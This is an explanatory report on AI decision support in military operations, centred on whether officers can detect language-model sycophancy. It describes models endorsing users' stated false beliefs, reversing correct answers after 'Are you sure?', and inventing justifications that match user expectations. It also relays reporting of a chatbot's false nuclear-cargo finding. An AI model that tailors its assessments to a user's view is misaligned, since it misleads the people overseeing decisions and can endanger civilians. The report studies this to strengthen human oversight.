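# Human oversight of AI decision support in military operations: can operators tell when a model says what they want to hear?

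## AI advice in military headquarters and the people who check it

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions, while a person keeps the authority to decide. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Armed forces use decision-support systems to sort intelligence, nominate targets, match weapons to targets and draft plans. Military policy relies on the officer who makes the final decision to catch the software's mistakes.

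*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support software to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning later replaced many of the handwritten rules with patterns drawn from data. The paper explains the software's military use through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the American colonel John Boyd. The software sifts raw intelligence in the observe and orient stages, then helps in the decide stage by generating and ranking courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander to choose from.

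Militaries have recently begun using language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, alongside these systems. An officer can now ask a question in ordinary words and get a written assessment. Unlike older military software, language models tend to agree with the person asking. Whether officers can notice when a model has done this depends partly on where in a headquarters the advice arrives and what the people there can see.

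### One recommendation, from sensor to commander

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

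When drone video of a vehicle enters Maven, a computer-vision model matches the shapes in it against categories from its training images, and a labeled yellow box appears around the vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that blue outlines on the display mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and that an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes a munition and an aircraft or other platform for each target.

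An analyst first checks the box and label that a vision model has put on an image. She can call up other sensors covering the same spot to confirm or reject the label, which CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. The model usually gives a score with the label but no reasons, so she has no argument to test and must rely on the picture and whatever else she knows about the place.

If she confirms the target, it goes to a staff officer who plans the strike. His screen shows the available aircraft and weapons side by side, with their time to strike, distance and fuel needs. He can take the top-ranked option, pick another, or send the target back. He can usually reopen the video too, but his job is to match a weapon to the target, which a colleague has already confirmed.

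A legal adviser then checks the proposal against the law of armed conflict, asking whether the object is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This step comes from law and staff practice rather than from Maven, and headquarters differ in when and how they take it. The adviser can ask for more intelligence or advise against the strike, but normally cannot forbid it. The advice also depends on the accuracy of the file. If the file describes a compound as military, the adviser's reasoning starts from that description.

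The commander is responsible for the strike and can refuse it for any reason, but typically sees less raw material than anyone else in the chain, receiving a location, a proposed weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation. The analyst, the staff officer and the commander can each stop the strike, while the lawyer can only advise against it. Everyone after the analyst depends heavily on what people earlier in the chain pass along.

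The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, shows how badly this can go. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran. The Pentagon has not published its internal inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report of the findings, which relies on officials familiar with the inquiry and puts the number of children killed at 123. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, even though satellite images showed separating walls and a playground. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database.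 If that is right, a planner, lawyer or commander who opened the target's record years later would have seen it listed as a military site.

Maven also allows a much smaller staff to do the same work. CSIS quotes an assessment that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Much of the labour saved was tedious, since the old staffs spent most of their time fetching data and moving it between machines. But a smaller staff is also less likely to include someone who happens to know that a compound has become a school.

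Some intelligence products may soon involve no analyst at all. In March 2026, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, announced a plan for Maven to start sending commanders intelligence by June that no human had handled, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Under this plan, the commander receiving a finding would be the first person able to reject it.

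### Where the officer's opinion enters

Maven's computer vision is a classifier, which takes in data about the world and outputs a label. Its weapon recommender is a ranker, which outputs an ordered list. Israel's Gospel and Lavender are similar kinds of system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes them as decision-support systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to press accounts, Gospel nominates buildings, while Lavender rates how likely individual people are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli army has disputed that description of Lavender and calls it a database for cross-checking intelligence.

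As publicly described, none of these systems takes an officer's opinion of the case as an input, so a colonel who is certain that a vehicle is a missile launcher will get the same yellow box as one who is certain it is a water truck.

A commander's wishes can still shape the output by another route. Many classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before a case counts as a nomination. Suppose a system scores several thousand people, and at a strict threshold it nominates 100, of whom 90 really are combatants. The commander wants more targets and lowers the threshold. Now the system nominates 400, of whom 280 are combatants. He has his longer list, and the number of people on it by mistake has gone from 10 to 120. The model has not changed at all. (The figures are invented, but most classifiers involve a trade of this kind.)

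Kahn and colleagues see Lavender as an example of this. Citing later reporting, they attribute how Israel used it to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement, and they think the early claim that operators had only seconds to review each target was probably wrong. If they are right, the most important decision came before any operator looked at a name. A threshold does have one advantage for oversight, because it is a number that somebody chose and that applies to every case alike, and an inspector can ask who set it and why.

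A language-model assistant works differently because it computes its answer from the whole prompt, including the intelligence reports, the instructions, the officer's question, and anything he has written about what he thinks is happening. He might ask for an assessment of enemy activity at a river crossing, or he might write that the crossing looks to him like a feint and ask for an assessment of that. The model's input differs between the two requests even if the attached reports are identical. The officer can also convey his view without stating it, by submitting a draft that already contains a conclusion or by asking the model to "confirm" something.

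Maven now contains both sorts of software. CSIS, citing unpublished Palantir documents, lists several language-model tools in Maven. Maven Threads answers questions about documents a user uploads, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the imagery agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. An officer is likely to have an opinion on such matters before asking a model about them.

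The two can also run in sequence. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from drone sensors went into Maven and then to a language-model agent, which recommended possible next steps. The officer's opinion doesn't affect the detections in such a chain, but it may well affect the agent's written interpretation of them, which is the part that reads like advice.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

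The most reliable information comes from named officials. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both men were promoting the programme, and their counts of users and strikes don't show how often the recommendations were right or how often anyone rejected one. Mazol's total also doesn't separate people who consult the map from those who put questions to a language model.

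Maven was in every American combatant command (the regional and functional headquarters that run operations) by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a new licence has opened it to all Marine Corps commands since 1 October, and that Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. Defense officials also told Terrill that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The Coast Guard was still only pursuing Maven in November, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. NATO bought a version in 2025.

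The language models inside Maven have changed within the year. Anthropic's Claude powered these features until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", and that users had liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later gave a similar account on American television. He said the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Changing models makes checking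 harder, because an officer who has learned when one assistant tends to go along with him cannot assume that its replacement behaves the same way.

The military also uses AI a lot outside Maven. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, recently added OpenAI and xAI models to Google's Gemini, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. One official, whom Vincent does not name, has told subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted them to learn the tools, but the rule also means they will often give the model a draft after they have already reached a conclusion.

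The evidence for other claims is weaker. Press reports are the source for the claim that American forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Palantir's best-known demonstration of an assistant proposing courses of action, from 2023, showed an imagined scenario. For Ukraine, Kahn and colleagues name Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, systems that pool battlefield sensor data and use it to make recommendations.

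### Terms for relying on a machine, and for failing to

A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it, such as the Maven user who has to order a strike after the software has ranked the weapons. Officials often cite this person as the safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said of the Iran campaign that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that having a human in the loop gives, by itself, a false sense of security. She points out that the Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the climb better than they can and manual correction makes crashes more likely. A person adds safety at a given step only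 if they can do something there that the machine cannot, so an officer reviewing advice needs some way to tell good advice from bad.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where the user follows bad guidance, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no alert came. If the officials' account is correct, Minab involved an error of omission, because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence and took the absence of a flag as reassurance. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Sankar has called the claim of over-reliance inaccurate and thinks human error was the likely cause, though he defers to the final report.

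The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their reading, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The case counters the idea that more suspicion of the machine is always safer.

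*Calibrated trust* lies between the two, and means relying on a source more or less heavily depending on how often it is right. An analyst with calibrated trust might accept vehicle labels from clear desert imagery almost at a glance, but check each one by hand once the unit moves to a forested region. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns commanders about such moves because AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. To calibrate her trust, the analyst has to find out at least some of the time whether the labels were right, and in war she often will not.

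*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied view, whether or not that view is right. Suppose a logistics officer writes that a brigade can cover 120 kilometres overnight and asks an assistant to check the plan. The assistant endorses the figure. If he had left the figure out and asked how far the brigade could get, the assistant would have warned him about the single bridge on the route. CSET's list of the ways language models mislead users includes confident errors and invented justifications. A sycophantic answer may contain both, though CSET does not use the term.

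### Why false agreement is hard to see

False agreement occurs when the user is wrong and the model endorses the user's view. Users experience it differently from an ordinary machine error, as the example of the vehicle by the wood shows.

If a vision model labels a water truck a missile launcher, an analyst who has watched the truck stop at three farms that morning has a reason to look again, because the label conflicts with what she saw. She may still accept the label despite this warning, which would be automation bias.

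In a different order of events, a staff officer first comes to believe, on his own, that the truck is a launcher. He tells a language-model assistant so, attaches the morning's reports, and asks whether the movements fit. The model answers that they do, citing the irregular halts, the tree cover and a route that avoids the main road. Each of those details may be accurate. Because the answer matches the officer's belief, he has no conflict to notice, and the answer looks the same as it would if the truck really were a launcher.

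When a machine's answer about a plain fact contradicts an officer's belief, the officer knows that he or the machine must be wrong. When the answer matches his belief, nothing on the screen shows whether both are right or both are wrong. A classifier can also be wrong in the same way as its user, by bad luck or because the picture misled them both, but the user's belief does not cause the classifier's error. An officer's belief can cause a sycophantic model's error, so the model's errors tend to occur where the officer is already mistaken. An officer who double-checks the advice only when it surprises him will miss these errors.

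The lawyer and the commander, who see the officer's assessment later, receive it together with an AI assessment that supports it. Unless someone shows them the prompt, they also have no way of knowing that the AI assessment began with the officer's opinion.

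## How a model comes to agree with the officer who asks

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and is then trained further to act as an assistant. Both stages push it towards agreement. *Digital yes-men* (2025), from the Asser Institute, a research institute for international law in The Hague, points out that human writing tends to be affirming and to avoid confrontation, so a model that imitates it learns to do the same. The later training then rewards this tendency.

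### How training comes to reward agreement

In the later stage, a company shows people a question and two answers the model has written, and asks which one they prefer. According to the Asser Institute, people give higher ratings to answers that match their own beliefs. Someone who thinks tanks can't cross a certain marsh will tend to prefer the answer that agrees, particularly if checking would take an hour.

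There are too few human ratings to guide the whole of training, so the company trains a second model, known as a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose people compare many pairs of otherwise equally good answers in which one answer agrees with the person asking, and they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model has to score agreeing answers about 0.4 higher. It learns this preference from the ratings, though nobody programmed it to value agreement, just as it learns that people prefer correct grammar.

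The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, and a number usually written as β sets the strength of that penalty. If this training ran to its mathematical optimum, the assistant's odds of giving answer A rather than B would be its old odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). An assistant that used to agree half the time would, with β at 0.1, have odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of agreeing. A 60% preference among the raters would have become agreement 98% of the time. (The figures are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum and rewards many other qualities too, but optimisation can enlarge a slight preference in this way.)

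Raters also prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. This discourages sycophancy on questions that are easy to check, but an enemy's intentions rarely are. Rewarding advice that led to good decisions would be better, but it is much easier to measure whether the user liked an answer, as TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, notes.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the new version was too sycophantic. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* describes that version as noticeably more compliant and full of praise, at the expense of honest assessment. TechFeed reports that OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. This explanation fits the account above, at least for this update.

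Sycophancy persisted after one update was withdrawn. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found it in all 11 leading systems tested, Fortune (2026) reported.

A model may give a sycophantic answer even when it has learned the right one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research that traced this behaviour to the network's later layers, those closest to the output, where agreement with the user overrode facts the model had learned. If that is right, the same model may well give a better answer to an officer who doesn't state her opinion.

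*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) warns that the justifications language models invent also tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. It adds that these explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

### Five ways an officer's view reaches the model

Suppose an officer has overnight reports showing that the vehicle park at an enemy barracks is two-thirds empty and that fewer buildings are lit. She attaches them and asks, "What is the battalion at this barracks doing?" The assistant answers, "Most of the vehicles have gone from the park. The battalion may have left, or it may have moved its vehicles under cover. I can't tell which from the reports." In fact, the battalion has hidden its vehicles in a nearby wood. This example and its variations below are invented, and the reports are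 the same in each.

An officer can most directly prompt a model to agree by stating a belief. Suppose the officer writes, "I think the battalion has left for the front. What do these reports show?" The assistant answers, "The reports support a departure. The vehicle park has largely emptied and activity in the buildings has dropped." Both details are accurate, but the answer leaves out the possibility that the vehicles are hidden. Researchers test this effect with equally plain sentences. The prompts in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) include "I believe the answer is", followed by one of the options. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a view in the first person draws more sycophancy than the same view in the third person. "I think the battalion has left" should therefore be riskier than "Brigade thinks the battalion has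 left".

An officer can also push back on a good answer. When the assistant says that the reports don't settle the matter, she replies, "Are you sure? That looks like a departure to me." She offers no new evidence, but the assistant answers, "You're right. An empty vehicle park on this scale most likely means that the battalion has left." *Claim Framing* cites Laban and colleagues (2024), who found that adding "Are you sure?" could make models reverse correct answers. This makes oversight harder, because a conscientious officer may challenge an answer to test it. If the assistant gives way, she may mistake the error she caused for a correction.

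A leading question assumes that the officer's view is true. She asks, "Why did the battalion leave last night?" and the assistant answers, "It probably left to reinforce the front, where fighting intensified on Tuesday." She never said "I think", but her question only makes sense if the battalion has left. The evidence on leading questions is less direct. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions. A leading question falls somewhere between the two because it implies a statement.

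A prompt may also include the commander's intent, a short text that sets out the purpose of an operation and the situation the commander wants at the end of it. Staff officers have good reason to paste it in, since their plans are supposed to serve it. Suppose the text reads, "With the enemy gone from the barracks, we will seize the bridge by dawn." When the officer asks for the main risks to the operation, the assistant lists fuel, fog and the weight limit of the bridge, but leaves out the battalion in the wood. The assistant ought to follow the commander's goal, but the same sentence also assumes that the enemy has left the barracks, and nothing in it separates that assumption from the order.

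Some assistants also save notes from earlier sessions and add them to later prompts. On Monday the officer mentions that she expects the battalion to leave that week. On Thursday she asks the neutral question, "What is the battalion at this barracks doing?" The assistant answers, "In line with the departure you were expecting, the battalion appears to have left." A colleague who reviewed Thursday's question would find nothing wrong with it, because she stated her expectation in Monday's session.

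Experiments most directly support the routes through stated beliefs and pushback. The routes through pasted intent and memory are inferred from the fact that a model's answer depends on its whole prompt, including text the officer did not type that day.

A model should give some weight to an officer's view, because someone who has watched a barracks for a month may know things that the reports leave out. But *A Rational Analysis* cites research which found that models shifted further towards the user's beliefs than a rational reasoner would have done with the same information.

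*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* is designed to separate deference from reasonable use of evidence by attributing the endorsement of an answer to different sources, such as the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a reference work. In some prompts, a university professor backs one option and the user backs another. Other prompts state that a source is 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. A model that was weighing evidence would give more weight to the 90% source than to the 20% one, and would not give a source extra weight just because it was the user.

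### Measuring how far an answer leans

A simple measure of sycophancy compares how often a model endorses a claim in two conditions:

sycophancy = (rate of endorsing the claim when the user asserts it) − (rate of endorsing it when the user states no view)

Suppose a tester has 200 false claims about military vehicles. A model endorses 30 of them (15%) when the user states no view and 110 (55%) when the user asserts them, so its sycophancy on this test is 40 percentage points. Another model endorses 100 (50%) when the user states no view and 116 (58%) when the user asserts them, a difference of only 8 points. The second model is much less sycophantic, but it will agree with a mistaken officer slightly more often because it is less accurate about vehicles to begin with. A buyer would want both rates as well as the difference.

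Such a test should use false claims if the aim is to find false agreement. If the claims are true, or nobody knows whether they are, some of the difference may come from the model reasonably using what the user told it.

*Claim Framing* notes that most studies report a cruder measure, a single "flip rate", which is the share of answers that change under pressure. This rate can mislead because a model that is unsure between two answers may switch for reasons other than deference. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures how unsure the model is about each question and plots the chance that it abandons its answer against that uncertainty. This separates a general tendency to give way from a tendency to give way on hard questions. The second may matter more for a headquarters, since staffs are likely to want advice on cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

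*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) gives the clearest published rate of agreement. When users stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The models would have picked some of the same wrong answers even if users had stated no opinion. The formula subtracts those cases, so sycophancy on this measure is lower than 63.7 points.

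Figures from 2026 use different measures. TechFeed reports that in the *Science* study, AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which compares the models with people instead of with themselves. It also reports a 24-point swing depending on how a prompt is written. These numbers aren't directly comparable, and they describe general-purpose models. An assistant inside Maven has its own instructions and documents, either of which could make it more or less agreeable, and its underlying models have changed this year.

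Tests built for military use have measured dangers other than sycophancy. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three language models through 90 simulated crises and measured how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how much harm to civilians they tolerated. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. But the models made the decisions themselves, with no officer whose opinion they could agree with, so a model could do well on all four of Drinkall's metrics and still be highly sycophantic.

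### What sycophancy could do to a headquarters

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) gives the fullest argument that sycophancy is a military problem in its own right. Kwik researches international law at the Asser Institute. In the institute's example, an officer would prefer a target to be clear of civilians, and an assistant tells him it is, when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

Kwik expects harm on two timescales. In the short term, sycophancy worsens biases that officers already have. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already think, is an obvious candidate. An officer who is 60% sure of something asks about it in a way that reveals his leaning, gets a page of support, and becomes 80% sure without having learned anything about the enemy.

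In the long term, Kwik expects organisational overtrust, in which a whole institution relies on the tool more than it should. The tool's reputation could contribute to this. A headquarters is likely to judge a tool partly by what its officers think of it, and one that seldom contradicts experienced officers will seem to have good judgment. The headquarters then uses it for more tasks and checks it less. Its false agreements never appear in the record as errors, because everyone involved thought the answer was right at the time.

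Kwik's argument is theoretical, as the abstract makes clear. Some evidence supports the short-term part. *SWAY* cites 2026 research in which models reinforced users' false beliefs and made users more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. The long-term part is harder to assess, because armies do find out about some of their mistakes. If a patrol runs into the battalion in the wood, somebody will ask why the staff thought the battalion had left. Overtrust should grow more slowly in a headquarters that traces such failures back to the prompt than in one that blames the reports. Kwik doubts that better design can ever remove sycophancy completely, so he wants user training as well as technical fixes.

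*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called the tendency a "severe threat" as the armed forces rely more on automated systems. Like Kwik, the newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback. It warned that sycophantic models could distort assessments and ignore alternatives, enclosing users in "information cocoons" and justifying choices already made. It said this makes miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely.

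PLA Daily named wargaming as one of the activities at risk, along with command and intelligence assessment. A wargame is meant to test a plan against an opponent who doesn't cooperate. If a language model plays the enemy and has read the plan, it could produce an enemy that behaves as the planners expect, and the plan would pass without being properly tested. Liu's report gives no example of this or of any other failure in the Chinese forces. The article is evidence that the Chinese military takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

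### Do senior, confident commanders get the most tilted answers?

A sentence attributed to a CSET brief on how AI failures could escalate a crisis says that the more experience and conviction a commander expresses to a model, the more likely the model is to cave in to his expectations. If this is true, the answers behind the most important decisions would be the least reliable. The executive summary CSET published for the brief does not make this claim. It discusses unforeseen failures, bad information and compromised systems, and it advises leaving questions such as an adversary's intent to human judgment. Whatever its source, the claim is a prediction about how models behave, so it can be compared with experiments.

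Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models defer more to users who claim expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* had users present themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the effect on sycophancy was never more than 4.4% for any one model. The models deferred to beginners about as readily as to people who claimed to know the subject. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* found that models were generally more likely to give way as the user claimed more authority, up to the level of an expert in the field. Claimed expertise made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to give way overall. For GPT-5.4, it only changed how steeply the likelihood of giving way rose with the model's own uncertainty. It had both effects on Olmo 3.1 32B.

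The two studies' results may differ because they tested different situations. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, the user claimed authority while pushing back on an answer the model had already given, whereas *When Truth Is Overridden* measured agreement with an opinion the user had stated. The studies also used different models. So the claim may hold for some models when a confident user argues with them, but it has little support as a general rule.

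Rank also combines several things that can vary independently. *Claim Framing* separately tests expertise ("I am an expert in this area"), confidence ("I am very sure") and the relative standing of the user and the AI. A lieutenant may be certain and wrong while a colonel is openly unsure. Neither of the experiments on expertise tested military rank. A general's view is also more likely to reach the model through a staff officer who writes "the general believes" than from the general directly. The third-person phrasing might weaken the model's tendency to agree, but the mention of a general might strengthen it again.

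### Did sycophancy shape American decisions on Iran?

A blog post written three weeks into the Iran war made an early version of the claim that sycophantic AI had helped lead the United States into it. In the post, which *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* (2026) quotes, the blogger said that AI simulations had projected a rapid collapse of the regime and that AI logistics models had forecast control of the Strait of Hormuz within 12 hours, but the war went very differently.

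Other outlets repeated the idea with varying degrees of caution. The Ukrainian outlet ITnews called it a "provocative hypothesis" in *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ*. AI Productivity cited an unnamed analysis arguing that sycophancy had played a central role, but then set aside "the specific details of how AI was used in those deliberations", on which the claim depends. In a self-described "hot take", *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, Marcus wrote that it was not hard to imagine senior leaders at the department succumbing to flattery from a model, but he offered no evidence that any of them had.

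The failure of a forecast does not show that sycophancy caused it. Even if the AI forecasts existed and were as optimistic as the blogger said, old data or a bad assumption about Iranian politics could have produced them, and a simulation does not have to involve a language model. Sycophancy would be the cause only if the prompts had reflected the planners' hopes and this had changed the answers.

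A simpler explanation in the public record is that decision-makers received unwelcome advice and did not act on it. Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, argues that the intelligence agencies did warn the administration when they assessed Iran's capabilities, pointed to the vulnerability of the Strait of Hormuz and complicated the case for war, and that the president went ahead anyway.

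Officials have described using Maven to choose targets and weapons, as Klare reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), O'Connor reports that former officials say the AI systems largely performed as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. That would be a serious mistake about what the software was for, but a leader can make it without any model having agreed with him. Somebody in Washington may still have asked a chatbot about the war and received a flattering answer, but no one has produced such an exchange.

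No operational case of sycophancy is publicly documented, in Iran or anywhere else. The nearest is an incident from spring 2026, which CNN reported on 18 September, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays the details. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific gave a chatbot a Chinese ship's manifest and classified signals intelligence. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Service members were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake.

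CNN's sources described a plain error, but they didn't say what the analyst suspected beforehand or how the analyst worded the request. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If the analyst asked only what the ship was carrying, the chatbot made the mistake on its own, but if the analyst asked whether the cargo could be nuclear equipment, the suspicion may have produced the answer. An investigator could check whether it did by recovering the original prompt and giving the same model the same documents with the suspicion left out.

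## What agreement is worth as evidence

An officer thinks a battalion has left its barracks. She tells the assistant so, and it agrees. This gives her some reason to be more confident. How much more confident she should be depends on how often the assistant would have agreed with her if the battalion were still there.

### How far an agreeing answer should move her

Suppose an officer states her view on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the battalion has left, and asks a model. With probability s, the model agrees with her whatever she said. Otherwise it answers from the reports alone, and that answer is right with probability a. Suppose also that the answer from the reports is equally likely to be wrong whether she is right or wrong.

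If she is right, the model agrees with probability s + (1 − s)a, because it either defers to her or reads the reports correctly. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − a), because it either defers to her or makes the same mistake by itself. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, she should multiply the odds that she is right by the ratio of the two:

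factor = [s + (1 − s)a] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − a)]

Let a be 0.8, and suppose the officer starts out 60% sure, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model never defers, the factor is 4, her odds become 6 to 1, and she should be about 86% sure. If it defers half the time, the factor is 1.5, her odds become 2.25 to 1, and she should be about 69% sure, even if the answer on her screen is word for word the same.

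Over 100 such questions, she is right on 60 and wrong on 40. The honest model agrees with 48 of her right views and 8 of her wrong ones. The model that defers half the time agrees with 54 of her right views and 24 of her wrong ones, so it wrongly agrees with her three times as often.

| Probability that the model agrees regardless (s) | Factor | An officer who is 60% sure should reach | Wrong views endorsed, out of 40 |
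|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 86% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 76% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 24 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 64% | 32 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 60% | 40 |

(These figures illustrate the formula and do not describe any real system. As a rough guide, the 63.7% average rate of agreement with wrong opinions in *When Truth Is Overridden* would correspond to an s of about 0.55 if a were 0.8.)

Greater accuracy helps little, because the factor can never exceed 1/s. If a model defers half the time and is always right the rest of the time, the factor is 2, and its agreement would raise the officer's confidence from 60% to 75%. She would learn more from the agreement of an honest model that gets one question in five wrong.

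### Why disagreement keeps its full weight

A model that contradicts the officer cannot have been deferring to her. It disagrees with probability (1 − s)(1 − a) if she is right and (1 − s)a if she is wrong. The (1 − s) cancels from the ratio, which leaves (1 − a)/a, or one quarter when a is 0.8. Her confidence should fall from 60% to about 27%, whatever the value of s. (The exception is a model that always defers, which never disagrees.)

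Sycophancy makes disagreement rarer. In the same 100 questions, the honest model objects 44 times and is right 32 times, while the model that defers half the time objects 22 times and is right 16 times. Objections from the two models are equally reliable, but the operator gets half as many from the second.

People may already treat an AI's agreement differently from its disagreement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave a recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 revisions, participants who were nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the assistant agreed with them, and changed them much more when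 it disagreed. On average, an "over 21" recommendation stopped having any effect once a participant's own estimate reached a little over 60%.

A sycophantic model would do little harm to an officer who ignored confirmation in this way. But the assistant in the experiment showed only a short label, which it produced without access to the participant's opinion of the photograph. The officer may find it harder to ignore a page of reasons for what she already believes.

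### When the officer and the model are not independent

The formula assumes that the officer and the model make mistakes independently. In a headquarters, they often read the same reports. If an old database entry lists a school as a barracks, both may reach the same wrong answer. Their agreement is then worth less than the formula suggests, even if the model never defers to the officer.

The model may also treat the officer's view as evidence, and it can be right to do so. Suppose the officer is right 90% of the time, the model's own reading is right 80% of the time, and the model must give its best overall answer as a yes or a no. When its reading conflicts with hers, the odds favour her by 9 to 4. A rational model would agree with this officer every time, so she would learn nothing from its agreement. She would do better to ask for its reading of the reports alone, or for a probability.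 If it combined the evidence correctly, it would put the probability that she was right at about 97% when its own reading matched hers and 69% when it didn't.

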